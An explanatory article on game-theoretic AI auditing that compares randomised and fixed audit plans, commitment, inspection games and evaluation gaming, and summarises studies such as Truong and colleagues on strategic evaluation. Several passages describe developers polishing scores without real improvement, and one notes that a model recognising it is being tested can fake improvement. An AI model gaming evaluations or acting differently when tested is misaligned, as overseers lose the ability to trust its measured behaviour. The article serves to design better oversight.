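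Attrition works even if the firm doesn't know the schedule. In runs where the true figure starts at 0.30, the firm cuts its sample in every round, so a gap of 0.05 looks like noise. Of the five policies, only the minimum-sample rule detects it, in round 2. The other four never do, and neither would an auditor who checked all twelve rounds with the same test. With the regular schedule, measured harm to the people in the reports is 39, down from 400 under Drift, but the people the firm has left out suffer harm of 534. In such a case d is zero, so a less predictable schedule can't help and the auditor needs a better test.

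Burnat and Davidson took the simulation's settings from published audits of a European database of content-moderation decisions and didn't use any platform's own records. The firm's strategies in the simulation are simple probes, and they don't claim these are the best a firm could do. The simulation therefore shows that a firm that knows the schedule can escape, but not how often real firms try.

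### When the odds are secret too

If the adversary sees neither the odds nor the draw, it has to guess how the auditor will choose. In a zero-sum game, the auditor's best odds are the same as when the adversary knows them. This follows from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. In an audit, the theorem means that the lowest expected harm the auditor can guarantee, even if the adversary knows the auditor's odds, equals the highest expected harm the adversary can guarantee, even if the auditor knows the adversary's odds.

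In the three-area example, the adversary can guarantee an expected harm of 3.87 by putting its failure in A with probability 6/31, in B with probability 10/31 and in C with probability 15/31. The probability times the harm is then 60/31, or 1.94, in each area, so the expected harm without an audit would be three times that, 5.81. Auditing any one area prevents 1.94 and leaves 3.87.

This adversary fails most often in C, which the auditor examines only 3 per cent of the time. Examining C more often would not reduce the average harm from this adversary, and it would leave A more exposed to an adversary who noticed the change. An auditor who later saw the record of failures might mistakenly conclude that C needed more attention.

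Keeping the odds secret makes the adversary's task harder, though it doesn't change the auditor's best odds. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) point out in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that an attacker who sees the odds needs to know only its own payoffs, while one who can't see them must also know the defender's. A developer would have to guess how seriously the auditor takes each kind of harm, and it might guess wrong. But the auditor can't benefit from such mistakes while it uses the best odds, because every area then gives the adversary the same 3.87. To benefit, the auditor would have to choose different odds to exploit a particular mistake, and it would lose more if the adversary didn't make that mistake.

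### What commitment is worth

When the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, an auditor can gain by letting the adversary see the odds. The cost-cutting manager from the previous section saves 6 by neglecting area B unnoticed and 3 by neglecting A or C. If the auditor examines A, B and C with odds of 20, 60 and 20 per cent, the manager expects to save 2.4 whichever area it neglects. The auditor would prefer the manager to neglect C, where a failure does the least harm. Shifting the odds slightly away from C, such as to the 22, 61 and 17 per cent given earlier, means the manager expects to save most by neglecting C. The smaller the shift, the closer the expected harm comes to 4 × 0.8 = 3.2.

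If the manager can't see the auditor's odds, the auditor can't use them to steer the manager in this way. In the Nash equilibrium, the auditor's odds are still 20, 60 and 20 per cent, but the manager neglects A, B and C with probabilities 6/31, 10/31 and 15/31. Any other mixture by the manager would give the auditor a reason to shift its effort. The expected harm is again 3.87. Commitment is worth up to 0.67 because it influences the manager.

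von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that this advantage is general in games between two players. A player who commits first to the best available odds does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the game with simultaneous moves. The result also covers correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately advises each player and neither gains by ignoring the advice. Conitzer gives the intuition. The leader can always commit to the odds it would have used in the Nash equilibrium, and those odds leave the follower with the same best replies as before. If the follower settles ties in the leader's favour, the leader cannot lose by this, and it may have something better to commit to.

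Because of ties, *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) describes the leader's possible payoffs as an interval, which is a single value in all but exceptional games. Most of the paper's conclusions fail with three or more players, so an auditor shouldn't assume that the theorem covers several developers who respond to one another.

An auditor often doesn't know whether the developer can observe its odds. Korzhyk and colleagues show that in many security games this uncertainty doesn't affect the choice, because the best odds to commit to are also Nash equilibrium odds. They prove it under two conditions:

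- The attacker strikes only one target.
- A defender who can cover a group of targets together can also cover any part of that group.

Both conditions hold in the three-area example and for the cost-cutting manager, because each examination covers one area. Korzhyk and colleagues also model a defender who knows only the probability that the attacker is watching. If a set of odds is best under commitment and also belongs to a Nash equilibrium, it remains an equilibrium choice whatever that probability is.

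Air marshals don't meet the condition about groups, because a marshal who flies out must also fly back. An auditor might not meet it either if it can run a test suite only as a whole. Korzhyk and colleagues tested how much this matters by generating 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. With one attack and grouped targets, fewer than 6 per cent of games had committed odds that were not Nash odds, and none did once there were enough different groups to choose from.

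With several simultaneous attacks, the two solutions often differed. In one example, a defender can guard one of three targets and an attacker strikes two. The defender loses 11 from a strike on target 1, or 10 if it is guarded. Each strike on target 2 or 3 loses the defender 3, or nothing if that target is guarded. The attacker prefers target 1. If the attacker can see the defender's odds, the defender guards target 1 two-thirds of the time, which is just enough to make the attacker strike the other two, and expects to lose 5.

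If the attacker can't see how likely the defender is to guard each target, the defender can't deter an attack on target 1. Guarding that target reduces the loss by only 1, so the defender never guards it, the attacker always strikes it, and the expected loss rises to 12.5. In AI auditing, target 1 could be a serious failure that an audit can detect but do little to repair. An auditor would check for it mainly to deter the developer from risking it, which works only if the developer knows about the checks.

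### An auditor that cannot commit

In the previous section's deterrence example, a 20 per cent chance of an audit was just enough to keep a developer honest, assuming the auditor would carry out the audits. But an auditor who expects the developer to comply has a reason to skip them and save the money.

The *inspection game* describes this problem. The developer again gains 1 from an uncaught violation and loses 4 from a caught one. The auditor loses 1 for an audit and 10 for an uncaught violation. Tests are perfect, and both sides choose at the same time. Each cell lists the auditor's payoff first and the developer's second.

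| | Developer complies | Developer violates |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor audits | −1, 0 | −1, −4 |
| Auditor does not audit | 0, 0 | −10, +1 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the developer always complies, the auditor stops auditing. The developer then violates, the auditor resumes auditing, and the developer complies again. In the only equilibrium, both sides randomise, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

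Let p be the probability of an audit and v the probability of a violation. The developer is indifferent between complying and violating at its deterrence threshold, so p is 20 per cent. The auditor is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when the expected loss from not auditing, 10v, equals the cost of an audit, so v is 10 per cent.

If the penalty rises from 4 to 9, the deterrence threshold falls to 10 per cent, and p falls with it. The violation rate stays at 10 per cent because the auditor's calculation doesn't include the penalty. If developers violated less often than that, auditing would no longer be worthwhile, and the auditor would cut back until developers again had reason to violate. The heavier penalty even increases the share of cases with an uncaught violation, from 8 to 9 per cent, because the auditor checks less often.

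In general, if an audit costs c, an undetected violation costs the auditor H, and an audit finds a violation with probability d, then

v = c/(dH),

and p is the deterrence threshold divided by d, provided that both come out below 1. Cheaper audits and better tests therefore reduce violations, as does anything that makes the auditor care more about missing one. Halving d in the example doubles the violation rate to 20 per cent and the audit rate to 40 per cent.

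An auditor does much better if it announces the probability of an audit and is sure to keep to it. The developer complies when that probability is slightly more than 20 per cent, so the auditor spends about 0.2 on average, compared with an expected loss of 1 in the equilibrium without commitment. A higher penalty also becomes useful again. At a penalty of 9, a probability just above 10 per cent deters the developer, so the auditor's expected cost falls to about 0.1.

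An announcement alone doesn't achieve this. Conitzer notes that in a similar game, a player who merely states an intention would always gain by abandoning it, and the other player will expect this. The auditor needs something that penalises skipping the audits or makes it impossible, such as a contract that requires them or a separate body that makes the draw.

The penalty paradox also depends on the auditor being able to save money by not auditing. If the auditor has a budget that it must spend on audits, auditing one developer means losing the chance to audit another. Raising the penalty for one developer would then shift audits to others, where they might be useful.

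Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, find the same structure in the training of AI models. One model, the solver, produces answers, and another, the auditor, decides whether to send them for closer checking. Training rewards the solver less for a misaligned answer that the auditor catches. The solver also has some pull towards misaligned answers, such as confident guesses, because ordinary training can reward them. In equilibrium,

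audit rate = (pull towards misalignment) / (reward for a good answer − reward for a caught bad one)

and

alignment rate = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm).

Punishing the solver more heavily lowers the audit rate but doesn't change the share of answers that are aligned. With a pull of 1, the auditor checks 20 per cent of answers when the difference in rewards is 5, and 10 per cent when it is 10. If the auditor gains 10 for a catch, loses 1 for each audit and has no penalty for false alarms, 90 per cent of answers are aligned in both cases. Adding a penalty of 2 for each false alarm lowers this to 75 per cent, because it makes the auditor more reluctant to check.

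Agarwal and colleagues find that the two models don't simply settle at these equilibrium rates in training, because they don't necessarily return to them after a disturbance. They therefore adjust the rewards as training proceeds, using another program to search for rewards that produce good results. On programming tasks with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced hallucinations by as much as 52 per cent. That result supports adjusting rewards during training, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of a higher penalty, so the paradox remains a theoretical prediction here.

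### Is a secret fixed plan as good as a lottery?

An adversary can respond only to what it believes about the auditor's plan. If it thinks the auditor will examine A with a probability of 61 per cent, B with 35 per cent and C with 3 per cent, it will make the same decision whether the auditor used a random number generator or chose A months ago. A secret fixed plan can therefore work as well as a randomised one.

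John Harsanyi made this idea precise in 1973 with the *purification theorem*. In a mixed equilibrium each player is indifferent between several choices, so it seems odd that the player should mix them in exactly the right proportions. Harsanyi supposed that each player's payoffs vary slightly, in a way that only that player can see. Every player then has a definite best choice, but the others can't predict it. In all but unusual games, the frequencies of these choices approach those of the mixed equilibrium as the variation shrinks.

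Suppose that in the inspection game the auditor's cost of an audit varies uniformly between 0.9 and 1.1 from week to week. The developer's gain from a violation varies over the same range, and each side knows only its own figure. In equilibrium, the auditor audits whenever its cost is below 0.943, and the developer breaks the rule whenever its gain exceeds 1.081. Neither side randomises, yet the auditor audits in 21.3 per cent of weeks and the developer breaks the rule in 9.4 per cent. If the range narrows to between 0.99 and 1.01, the rates become 20.1 and 9.9 per cent, close to the 20 and 10 per cent of the mixed equilibrium.

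The theorem applies only if the auditor's private reasons for a choice are independent of anything the developer can see. The auditor's weekly workload might meet this condition. A widely known shortage of cybersecurity specialists would not, because a developer could infer from it that the auditor was unlikely to examine area A.

An auditor who plans by reasoning about known risks has a problem, because an intelligent adversary can reason the same way. In the three-area example, the auditor might choose A because failures there do the most harm. The adversary expects this and chooses B. The auditor foresees that and examines B, so the adversary returns to A, and then the auditor does too. The reasoning repeats, and neither side has a reason to stop at any particular step.

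An auditor who reasons one step further than the adversary prevents all the harm, but one who is a step behind loses 6 if it examines A and 10 if it examines B. An auditor who uses the lottery loses 3.87 on average, however far ahead the adversary thinks.

Trying to outguess the adversary can still be worthwhile if the auditor has good evidence about it. Suppose the auditor is sure that the failure is in A or B. Examining B beats the lottery only if the auditor is more than 61 per cent confident that the failure is in B. For A, the threshold is 35 per cent, because the loss from wrongly examining A is 6 instead of 10. An auditor who has worked with a developer for years may know enough to be that confident. But if the auditor asks a widely available language model to choose the area, the developer may be able to predict the choice by asking the same model.

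Leaks can also hurt an auditor who uses a lottery, but only if they reveal the draw. In the three-area example, the auditor loses nothing if only the odds leak. If the adversary learns the draw, expected harm rises to 7.55, the same as when the result is published. With the odds that are best for a hidden draw, the lottery still does better than always examining A as long as the chance of the draw leaking is below 58 per cent. Any leak of a secret fixed plan reveals the area to be examined, because there are no separate odds to leak.

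A secret plan also loses value with repeated use. If the auditor examines A at every release, the first audit or two may surprise the developer, but later ones won't. The auditor could invent a new secret plan each time, but would have to avoid habits that a developer might learn. Making a new draw each time with a random number generator avoids such habits with almost no effort. Outsiders may also find it easier to check a recorded draw than an auditor's private reasons, although proving that a draw was fair takes some care.

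### Learning from past audits

An auditor that keeps its odds secret still reveals something about them through its record, though slowly if there is only one audit per major release. Under the best odds in the three-area example, an auditor will draw A five times in a row about 9 per cent of the time, so five examinations of A don't prove that the auditor always goes there. Ten in a row would be much stronger evidence, because that happens less than 1 per cent of the time under those odds. After 20 audits, a developer's estimate of the 61 per cent chance of A would still have a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

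The effect of such errors depends on the game. When the auditor uses the best odds in a zero-sum game, a developer that estimates them wrongly can't do more harm than one that knows them exactly. But a mistake by the cost-cutting manager can increase the harm. At odds of 22, 61 and 17 per cent, neglecting C saves the manager only 0.15 more on average than neglecting A or B, a difference it could easily miss if it had to estimate the odds from a few past audits. If it neglected A by mistake, the expected harm would be 7.8 instead of 3.32. An auditor who wants to steer a developer towards neglecting the least harmful area should therefore publish the odds, or choose odds that make this difference larger.

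Korzhyk and colleagues review work on games in which the follower (here, the developer) sees the choice of the leader (the auditor) imperfectly. One early paper questioned whether committing to a fixed action then has any value. Later papers found that the leader keeps its advantage if it commits to a randomised strategy. These results describe equilibrium play, and a developer with five past audits to learn from may be far from equilibrium.

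Deterrence also weakens when developers learn only from experience. If an auditor picks two of ten developers in a fresh random draw each year, each developer has a 20 per cent chance of an audit in any given year, and about 33 per cent will have had none after five years. A developer that judges by its own history might conclude that the risk is close to zero and start breaking the rules. Publishing the odds and the past audits of all ten developers would correct that impression without revealing the next draw.

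A developer can also learn about the auditor's remaining choices during a single programme of audits. If the auditor in Burnat and Davidson's simulation secretly picked its four rounds at random from the twelve, a firm that noticed each check would know after the fourth that no more were coming. It could then inflate its figures in every remaining round, of which there would be 1.6 on average. A firm that had gone eight rounds without a check would know that the auditor had to check the last four.

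The auditor could avoid this by deciding separately in each round, with a one-in-three chance of a check. The firm could then learn nothing about future checks from past ones, but the auditor would need more than four checks about 37 per cent of the time. If that is too many, the auditor can try to carry out checks without the firm noticing, or wait until all twelve reports are in before randomly choosing which to check.

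### When the adversary had to act first

Waiting works because the adversary has to act before it can know the auditor's choices. Once the firm has filed its twelve reports and can't change them, the auditor can announce the four rounds without losing anything. The same is true if an attacker corrupted training data months ago, or if a developer decided last year to put its best engineers on one risk and neglect another.

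An adversary that cannot observe the auditor's choices may still predict them. If the auditor has examined A at every previous release, a developer planning its safety work a year ahead will expect another examination of A, and can neglect B before the auditor has planned the next audit. How predictable the plan is matters more than when the auditor made it. An auditor who realises that the developer is relying on the old pattern can examine B this time and find the failure, but this works only once, because the developer will then expect the auditor to change course.

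If the adversary didn't know that an audit would ever take place, it can't have taken the auditor's plan into account. The auditor should then look where the probability of a failure multiplied by its harm is greatest, as it would for accidental failures. If a failure is equally likely in A, B and C, the auditor should examine A, where a failure would do the most harm. Drawing lots would send the auditor to less harmful areas some of the time.

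An auditor should be sure that the adversary has finished acting before it relies on the advantage of acting second. A developer that hears of a planned examination of an area may still be able to repair the worst problems there, delete records or restrict the auditor's access. To keep the advantage, the auditor must either have a copy of the model and its records from before the announcement or keep the randomly drawn area private until the examination begins.

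## What does a developer do when it knows which behaviours will be tested?

The adversary in the three-area example looks for one place to fail. A cost-saving developer instead divides a limited amount of safety work among many behaviours, so the auditor's plan affects how much work each behaviour gets as well as which failures the audit finds.

### Two behaviours and one test

Suppose an auditor can test a model for only one of two behaviours, helping with hacking or deleting users' files. For each behaviour, the developer chooses an effort e, between 0 and 1, to reduce harm. This effort costs the developer e²/2, so each extra bit costs more than the last. The remaining harm is 1 − e. A test finds all the remaining harm in the behaviour it covers, and each unit of harm found costs the developer 0.8 in penalties and delays.

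If the developer expects a test of a behaviour with probability p, it chooses the e that minimises

0.8p(1 − e) + e²/2.

At effort level e, extra effort on a behaviour saves the developer 0.8p per unit and costs e per unit, where p is the probability that the auditor tests that behaviour. The developer therefore stops at e = 0.8p. If the auditor always tests for hacking, the developer puts 0.8 units of effort into addressing hacking and none into addressing file deletion. If the auditor picks one of the two at random with equal odds, and hides the choice until the work is done, the developer puts 0.4 units into each.

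| | Always test hacking | Equal odds, hidden draw |
|---|---|---|
| Effort on hacking, deletion | 0.8, 0 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| Remaining harm | 0.2, 1.0 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| Total harm | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Harm in the worst area | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Sum of squared harms | 1.04 | 0.72 |
| Developer's cost of effort | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Developer's expected penalty | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The lottery spreads effort across the two behaviours without increasing the total. With one test the odds add up to 1, so the two efforts add up to 0.8 whatever the odds are. The value of the lottery therefore depends on how harm adds up. If two small failures are as bad as one failure of their combined size, the auditor gains nothing by randomising. The lottery is better if a failure twice as large is more than twice as bad, as it is, for example, when harm is measured by the sum of squares.

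The developer would prefer the fixed plan. Under the lottery it spends half as much on safety work, but its total cost rises from 0.48 to 0.64 because the test finds more.

The auditor should also prefer the fixed plan if one behaviour matters much more than the other. If harm from hacking counts three times as much as harm from deletion, always testing for hacking leaves a weighted harm of 1.6, compared with 2.4 under the lottery. A developer that only wants to save money neglects file deletion but, unlike the adversary in a security game, doesn't try to make it worse.

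A larger penalty can change the comparison. At 1.6 per unit, a developer that expects a hacking test removes all the harm from hacking and does nothing about deletion, so the total harm is 1. Under the lottery, it puts 0.8 units of effort into each behaviour, and the total harm falls to 0.4. The lottery increases effort here because, under the fixed plan, the developer runs out of hacking harm to remove before the penalty has its full effect. The lottery can instead reduce effort when a behaviour needs a lot of work before its harm starts to fall, since a half chance of a test may then prompt no work. This is the core of the economist Edward Lazear's case for announcing a test.

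### Dividing an audit instead of drawing lots

An auditor who can split an examination between behaviours may not need to choose one at random. If half a week on each behaviour finds half the harm in each, the developer faces the same expected penalties as when the auditor picks one with equal odds, and again puts 0.4 into both. Burnat and Davidson study audits of this kind in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*.

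The auditor works from statistics about harm, such as how much more often a screening system wrongly flags one group than others. To protect the people in the data, a trusted service adds random noise to each statistic under *differential privacy*, a standard that limits how much any one person's record can affect the published figure. All the statistics share a fixed privacy budget, and a statistic given a larger share is more accurate.

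The auditor announces how it will divide the privacy budget and its follow-up capacity, such as investigators' time. The follow-up allocation π<sub>j</sub> is a share of that capacity, not a probability of audit. The service releases every statistic, and nothing is selected at random.

A statistic's visibility is its share of follow-up multiplied by a score from 0 to 1 for how informative it is. The developer minimises visibility times remaining harm, summed across the statistics, plus the cost of its safety work. It therefore works hardest on the most visible statistics.

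Burnat and Davidson work through a case with three statistics that each start with a harm of 1. The first matters three times as much to society as either of the others.

| | Equal shares | Shares that favour the first |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up capacity | 33%, 33%, 33% | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| Privacy budget | 1, 1, 1 | 2.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Remaining harm | 0.838 each | 0.687, 0.952, 0.952 |
| Harm weighted by importance | 4.191 | 3.966 |
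| Auditor's index | 3.308 | 2.742 |

The auditor's index, which Burnat and Davidson call the observability gap, multiplies each weighted harm by one minus its visibility. The index falls by about 17 per cent, but weighted harm falls by only 5 per cent, and the unweighted total rises slightly, from 2.51 to 2.59. An auditor can lower the index by examining an important behaviour more closely, even if no harm is reduced. If the developer had kept its safety work as it was under equal shares, the index would still have fallen to 2.73. Burnat and Davidson caution that the index isn't the expected amount of undetected harm. A regulator who cares about harm should look at the 5 per cent fall in weighted harm.

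They also prove that uneven visibility can backfire. In their simplest case, two statistics start with equal harm, the developer spends its whole safety budget, and the less visible statistic counts at least as much in the index. The developer works more on the more visible statistic, and the index ends up higher than if the developer had split its work equally. Safety work has diminishing returns in this model, so the extra work on the more visible statistic removes less harm than it would have on the other. With other harms and weights, the developer's response can lower the index.

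Burnat and Davidson's counterexample proves that dividing an auditor's attention in proportion to harm isn't always best. It has two statistics with equal harm and equal importance, so the proportional rule gives each half of both budgets. The first needs less of the privacy budget to become informative, so at equal shares it reaches 86 per cent of full informativeness and the second only 63 per cent. Extra accuracy is then worth more on the second, and moving some of the privacy budget there lowers the index. The gain is small, since moving a fifth of the first statistic's privacy budget lowers the index only from 0.948 to 0.945. The example doesn't prove that the proportional rule is usually bad.

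The simulated gains are larger. Burnat and Davidson's search procedure looks for an allocation that takes the developer's response into account. Compared with equal shares, it lowers the index by 5 to 14 per cent when all harms matter equally. When some harms matter more than others, it lowers the index by 20 to 44 per cent compared with equal shares, and by 13 to 20 per cent compared with shares proportional to importance. These ranges exclude the tightest privacy budget, at which all the policies did about equally well. The simulations assume that the developer sees the allocation and responds perfectly, and Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that nobody has tested whether real developers respond to announced follow-up plans. The gains are also measured on the index, so the reduction in harm may be much smaller.

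### When the evaluator's list is incomplete

So far the auditor has known every behaviour that matters. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers an evaluator that knows only some of the tasks people will use a model for. The developer may know of others from its own private tests, and some may be unknown to both.

Each task in the model has a social relevance, for example how often people encounter it. The evaluator publishes a scoring rule and a method for selecting tasks, and the developer trains a model in response. The evaluator then selects the tasks and posts the score. The developer wants a high score, while society wants good performance across all tasks, weighted by relevance.

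A developer that knows which tasks will be tested has no incentive to work on any others. Truong and colleagues prove that, for any incomplete published list, a missing task could be important enough that the developer's chosen model is worse for society than the best one available. This won't always happen, since training for the listed tasks may also improve others. Keeping the test questions secret doesn't solve the problem, because the developer is responding to the types of task on the list.

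Their remedy is to draw one task from a private list and use the model's performance on it as the score. A developer that doesn't know the list trains for all the tasks it thinks might be there, giving more weight to the likelier ones. Society's loss, compared with the best model, is at most

4B × TV,

where B is the largest difference in score that two models can have on any task. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the developer's beliefs are from social relevance. It is 0 when they match and 1 when they don't overlap at all. A developer whose beliefs match social relevance therefore trains the best model for society. The guarantee weakens quickly, however. If scores run from 0 to 1, it promises nothing once TV reaches 0.25.

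The secrecy of the list matters more here than the lottery. Suppose the developer knows which ten tasks are on the list. Its expected score is the same whether the evaluator draws one of them or averages all ten, so it trains the same model in both cases. The lottery saves the evaluator work but doesn't make the training broader. The developer trains more broadly only if it believes the list might include other tasks, which can be ones the evaluator never thought of. In the three-area example, the auditor could publish everything except the draw, but this evaluator must also keep the list secret.

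Repeated testing gradually reveals what the evaluator actually tests, and the developer trains more and more for it. A score based on a single task is noisy. Using k tasks cuts the variance to roughly 1/k, but the developer then sees k tasks each round. After t rounds, the tasks it has seen account for a share kt/(kt + N) of its beliefs about what will be tested, where N is the number of possible tasks. With 400 possible tasks and 8 per round, that share is one-sixth after 10 rounds and one-half after 50.

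To counter this, the evaluator has to widen its coverage. Truong and colleagues assume that complaints, incident reports and reviews reveal gaps in coverage, and are most likely to reveal the largest ones. Each round, the evaluator moves a fraction ρ of its testing towards a gap it has found. If ρ is 10 per cent, 12 per cent of the original bias remains after 20 rounds, plus an error that persists because each correction covers only tasks similar to the one that prompted it. Refreshing a test with new questions of the same types does not reduce the bias, because the same gaps remain.

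The experiment uses MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. From 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions, Truong and colleagues estimated that eight underlying skills explained the pattern of results. They then simulated an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator knew about four of the skills, which covered 90 of 400 tasks, and the developer had a fixed capacity to divide among all eight skills.

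When the evaluator published its tasks, the simulated developer neglected the other four skills, however many of the 90 tasks were revealed. When the evaluator hid them, a developer that knew of all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best result for society. Hiding the tasks helped less when the developer knew of fewer skills. Over 200 rounds without correction, the developer's choices moved steadily further from that best result, and faster when each round revealed more tasks. With a correction rate of 10 or 20 per cent, the loss rose at first and then fell.

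Truong and colleagues also derive a formula for how many tasks to use per round. It gives about 10 tasks at a correction rate of 1 per cent and 12 at 10 per cent, but 3 and 34 respectively worked best in the simulation. At the higher rate, many other numbers did almost as well, so the formula is at best a rough guide.

Nobody trained a model in this experiment. The MMLU-Pro data only gave the simulated tasks a realistic structure, and the developer's behaviour follows from the theory's assumptions. The correction rates may also be optimistic, since HELM, a public set of evaluations from Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, according to Truong and colleagues.

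### A better model or only a better score

A developer that knows the test can respond in two ways. It can train the model to refuse requests for hacking help in general, including requests the auditor never made. This is what Truong and colleagues mean by training to the test task, and the improvement is real, although it may be narrow. The developer can instead train the model on the auditor's own questions, or on their typical wording, and raise the score without changing how the model responds to anyone else. A model that recognises when it is being tested can produce the same false improvement without the developer intending it.

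The auditor sees the same score whether the developer has really stopped the model from helping with hacking or has only trained it to pass the test. The auditor can distinguish the two by asking for hacking help in different words and settings, because a real improvement should largely carry over to the new requests. Testing for file deletion wouldn't distinguish them, since a developer that has really fixed the hacking problem may have done nothing about deletion.

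*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives some indication of how large the effect is in practice. It estimates models' general capability from their results on many benchmarks. One set of estimates used nine benchmarks that AI companies had optimised for, and another used ten that they hadn't. The first set put models 0.12 capability units higher on average across 20 ways of linking the two sets, a difference the study calls small. This is mild evidence against large, general inflation of scores. The comparison can't separate narrow but real gains from false ones, and an average could hide a single developer that games its tests. Customers also pay for real capability, so companies may have less reason to fake a coding score than a safety score.

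Suppose the developer in the two-behaviour example can also spend effort s on polishing a behaviour's score, at a cost of s²/2. The measured harm is then 1 − e − s, or zero if that is negative, while the true harm is still 1 − e. If the auditor always tests for hacking, the developer puts 0.5 into reducing the harm from hacking and 0.5 into polishing its score. The measured harm is zero, but the true harm is 0.5, up from 0.2 when polishing wasn't possible.

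Under equal odds, the developer puts 0.4 into real work and 0.4 into polish for each behaviour. The test measures a harm of 0.2, but the true harm is 0.6. Total true harm is 1.2, against 1.5 under the fixed plan, because under the fixed plan the developer has no reason to continue once the measured harm reaches zero. But half of the apparent improvement is false under either plan. Choosing the behaviour at random doesn't make polish harder to do or easier to detect.

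Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, treat an audit as an added cost of faking. In their example, an applicant needs one more point to be accepted by a lender. Earning a credential costs 0.6, inflating a reported income costs 0.3, and inflating reported assets costs 0.2. Being caught leaves an applicant 2 worse off than being accepted, so a detection rate of p adds 2p to the cost of each fake.

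| Detection rate | Earn credential | Fake income | Fake assets | Applicant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Fake assets |
| 40% | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 | Earn credential |

Only the risk of detection differs between the two rows. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove in general that the detection probability needed to deter faking is the saving from faking divided by the loss from being caught. An AI auditor could raise the detection rate by retesting with fresh questions or by searching the training data for its own test.

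If applicants choose honesty when the costs are equal, the lender needs to detect only 20 per cent of faked assets and 15 per cent of faked incomes, rather than 40 per cent. But it has to check both. If it checked only assets, applicants would inflate their income at a cost of 0.3, even if the lender detected 40 per cent of faked assets. Finding the best allocation of checks becomes computationally hard when applicants have different overlapping ways to cheat and the lender's capacity is limited, because preventing one kind of cheating achieves little while another is still possible. A developer that can train on leaked questions, imitate their wording or submit a specially prepared version of its model poses the same problem.

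Deterring applicants from faking improvement doesn't guarantee that they will actually improve. If real improvement takes more effort than acceptance is worth, an applicant who can no longer fake it gives up. A developer in that position might cancel a release or withdraw a feature, which an auditor may or may not welcome.

More checking can also do harm, since audits sometimes accuse the honest. In a simplified version of their model, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that accuracy is highest at the lowest detection rate that stops faking. Above that rate, nobody is left to deter, so further checks only produce more false accusations. Like the other two models, this one is theoretical, and the supporting experiments are simulations.

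Whether to keep the checks secret depends on what developers believe. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti argue that concealing the detection rate can't improve deterrence in their model, because they assume that an applicant who can't see the rate won't overestimate it. Truong and colleagues instead rely on the developer overestimating what the evaluator knows. Neither paper measures what developers believe. An auditor can use both arguments by publishing how often it checks for faking and keeping its list of tasks private.

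A private test can still measure the wrong thing. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of six AI companies and 13 benchmarks, with language models making the companies' strategic decisions. They compared each benchmark's score with the satisfaction of the users whose needs that benchmark best matched. Replacing public benchmarks with private ones narrowed the gap between score and satisfaction on ten benchmarks and widened it on the other three.

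One of the three was a test of clinical reasoning, which mostly measured medical knowledge. Its private version gave more credit for general reasoning, where the simulated companies were stronger, so scores rose while users were no better served. Dave and colleagues had chosen how the private versions would differ from the public ones, and when they gave both versions the same weights, no benchmark's gap widened consistently. The result also depended on the set of benchmarks. With a different starting set, the clinical test never widened the gap in runs where simple rules replaced the language models. In rule-based runs with the original set, at least 93 per cent of the change came from the new scoring, and very little from companies changing what they built.

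## When is a fixed plan as good or better?

If a failure will occur in the same place whatever the auditor does, randomising has no advantage over the best fixed plan. A fixed or partly fixed plan can be better when the budget is too small to deter everyone, or when the auditor needs to compare results from year to year.

### Failures that don't respond to the audit

Suppose the failure in the three-area example is an accident that occurs in A with probability 0.2, in B with probability 0.5 and in C with probability 0.3. The expected harm without an audit is 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.3 = 6.2. Auditing A reduces the expected harm by 2, auditing B by 3 and auditing C by 1.2.

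| Plan | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Always A | 4.2 |
| Always B | 3.2 |
| Always C | 5.0 |
| Best odds against an adversary | 3.87 |

The lottery's result is the average of the other three, weighted by its odds: (19 × 4.2 + 11 × 3.2 + 1 × 5.0)/31 = 3.87. An average can't be lower than the lowest number in it, so no lottery can beat always examining B. The same argument works for any number of items and any probabilities, as long as the auditor's plan doesn't change those probabilities. If two plans tie for best, a lottery between them is only as good as either one.

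Deliberate misconduct can also stay the same whatever the audit plan. In Burnat and Davidson's simulation, the firm that adds 0.05 to every report represents a company that picks one flattering definition of an ambiguous measure and keeps using it. Any check will expose that firm, so making checks unpredictable adds nothing. The same is largely true of a developer that neglects safety work in every area.

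Auditors also have reason to choose their checks deliberately when errors can spread. *BRA-Audit* (2026) covers systems in which several AI agents pass work to one another, so one agent's mistake can affect every agent that relies on its work. Before a run starts, the method selects audit points to minimise the unchecked information that later agents inherit. If one agent supplies four others, checking the supplier protects all four from its mistakes, but checking one of the five agents at random would usually miss the supplier. An attacker who learned the audit points could corrupt an agent just after one of them, so such a plan is better for catching mistakes than sabotage.

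The lottery's one advantage against accidents is that it doesn't depend on knowing their probabilities. Suppose the auditor has confused A with B, and the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Always examining B then leaves an expected harm of 6.2, while the lottery leaves 3.87 wherever the failure occurs. An auditor with good incident records should use them, but one who is guessing might reasonably accept slightly more expected harm in exchange for protection against a wrong guess.

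### When the auditor doesn't know the cause

Auditors often can't tell in advance whether a failure will be an accident or the work of an adversary. Let s be the probability that it is strategic, and suppose that a strategic adversary knows the odds but not the draw. The expected harm is then

s × M + (1 − s) × (6.2 − 2p<sub>A</sub> − 3p<sub>B</sub> − 1.2p<sub>C</sub>),

where M is the largest of 10(1 − p<sub>A</sub>), 6(1 − p<sub>B</sub>) and 4(1 − p<sub>C</sub>).

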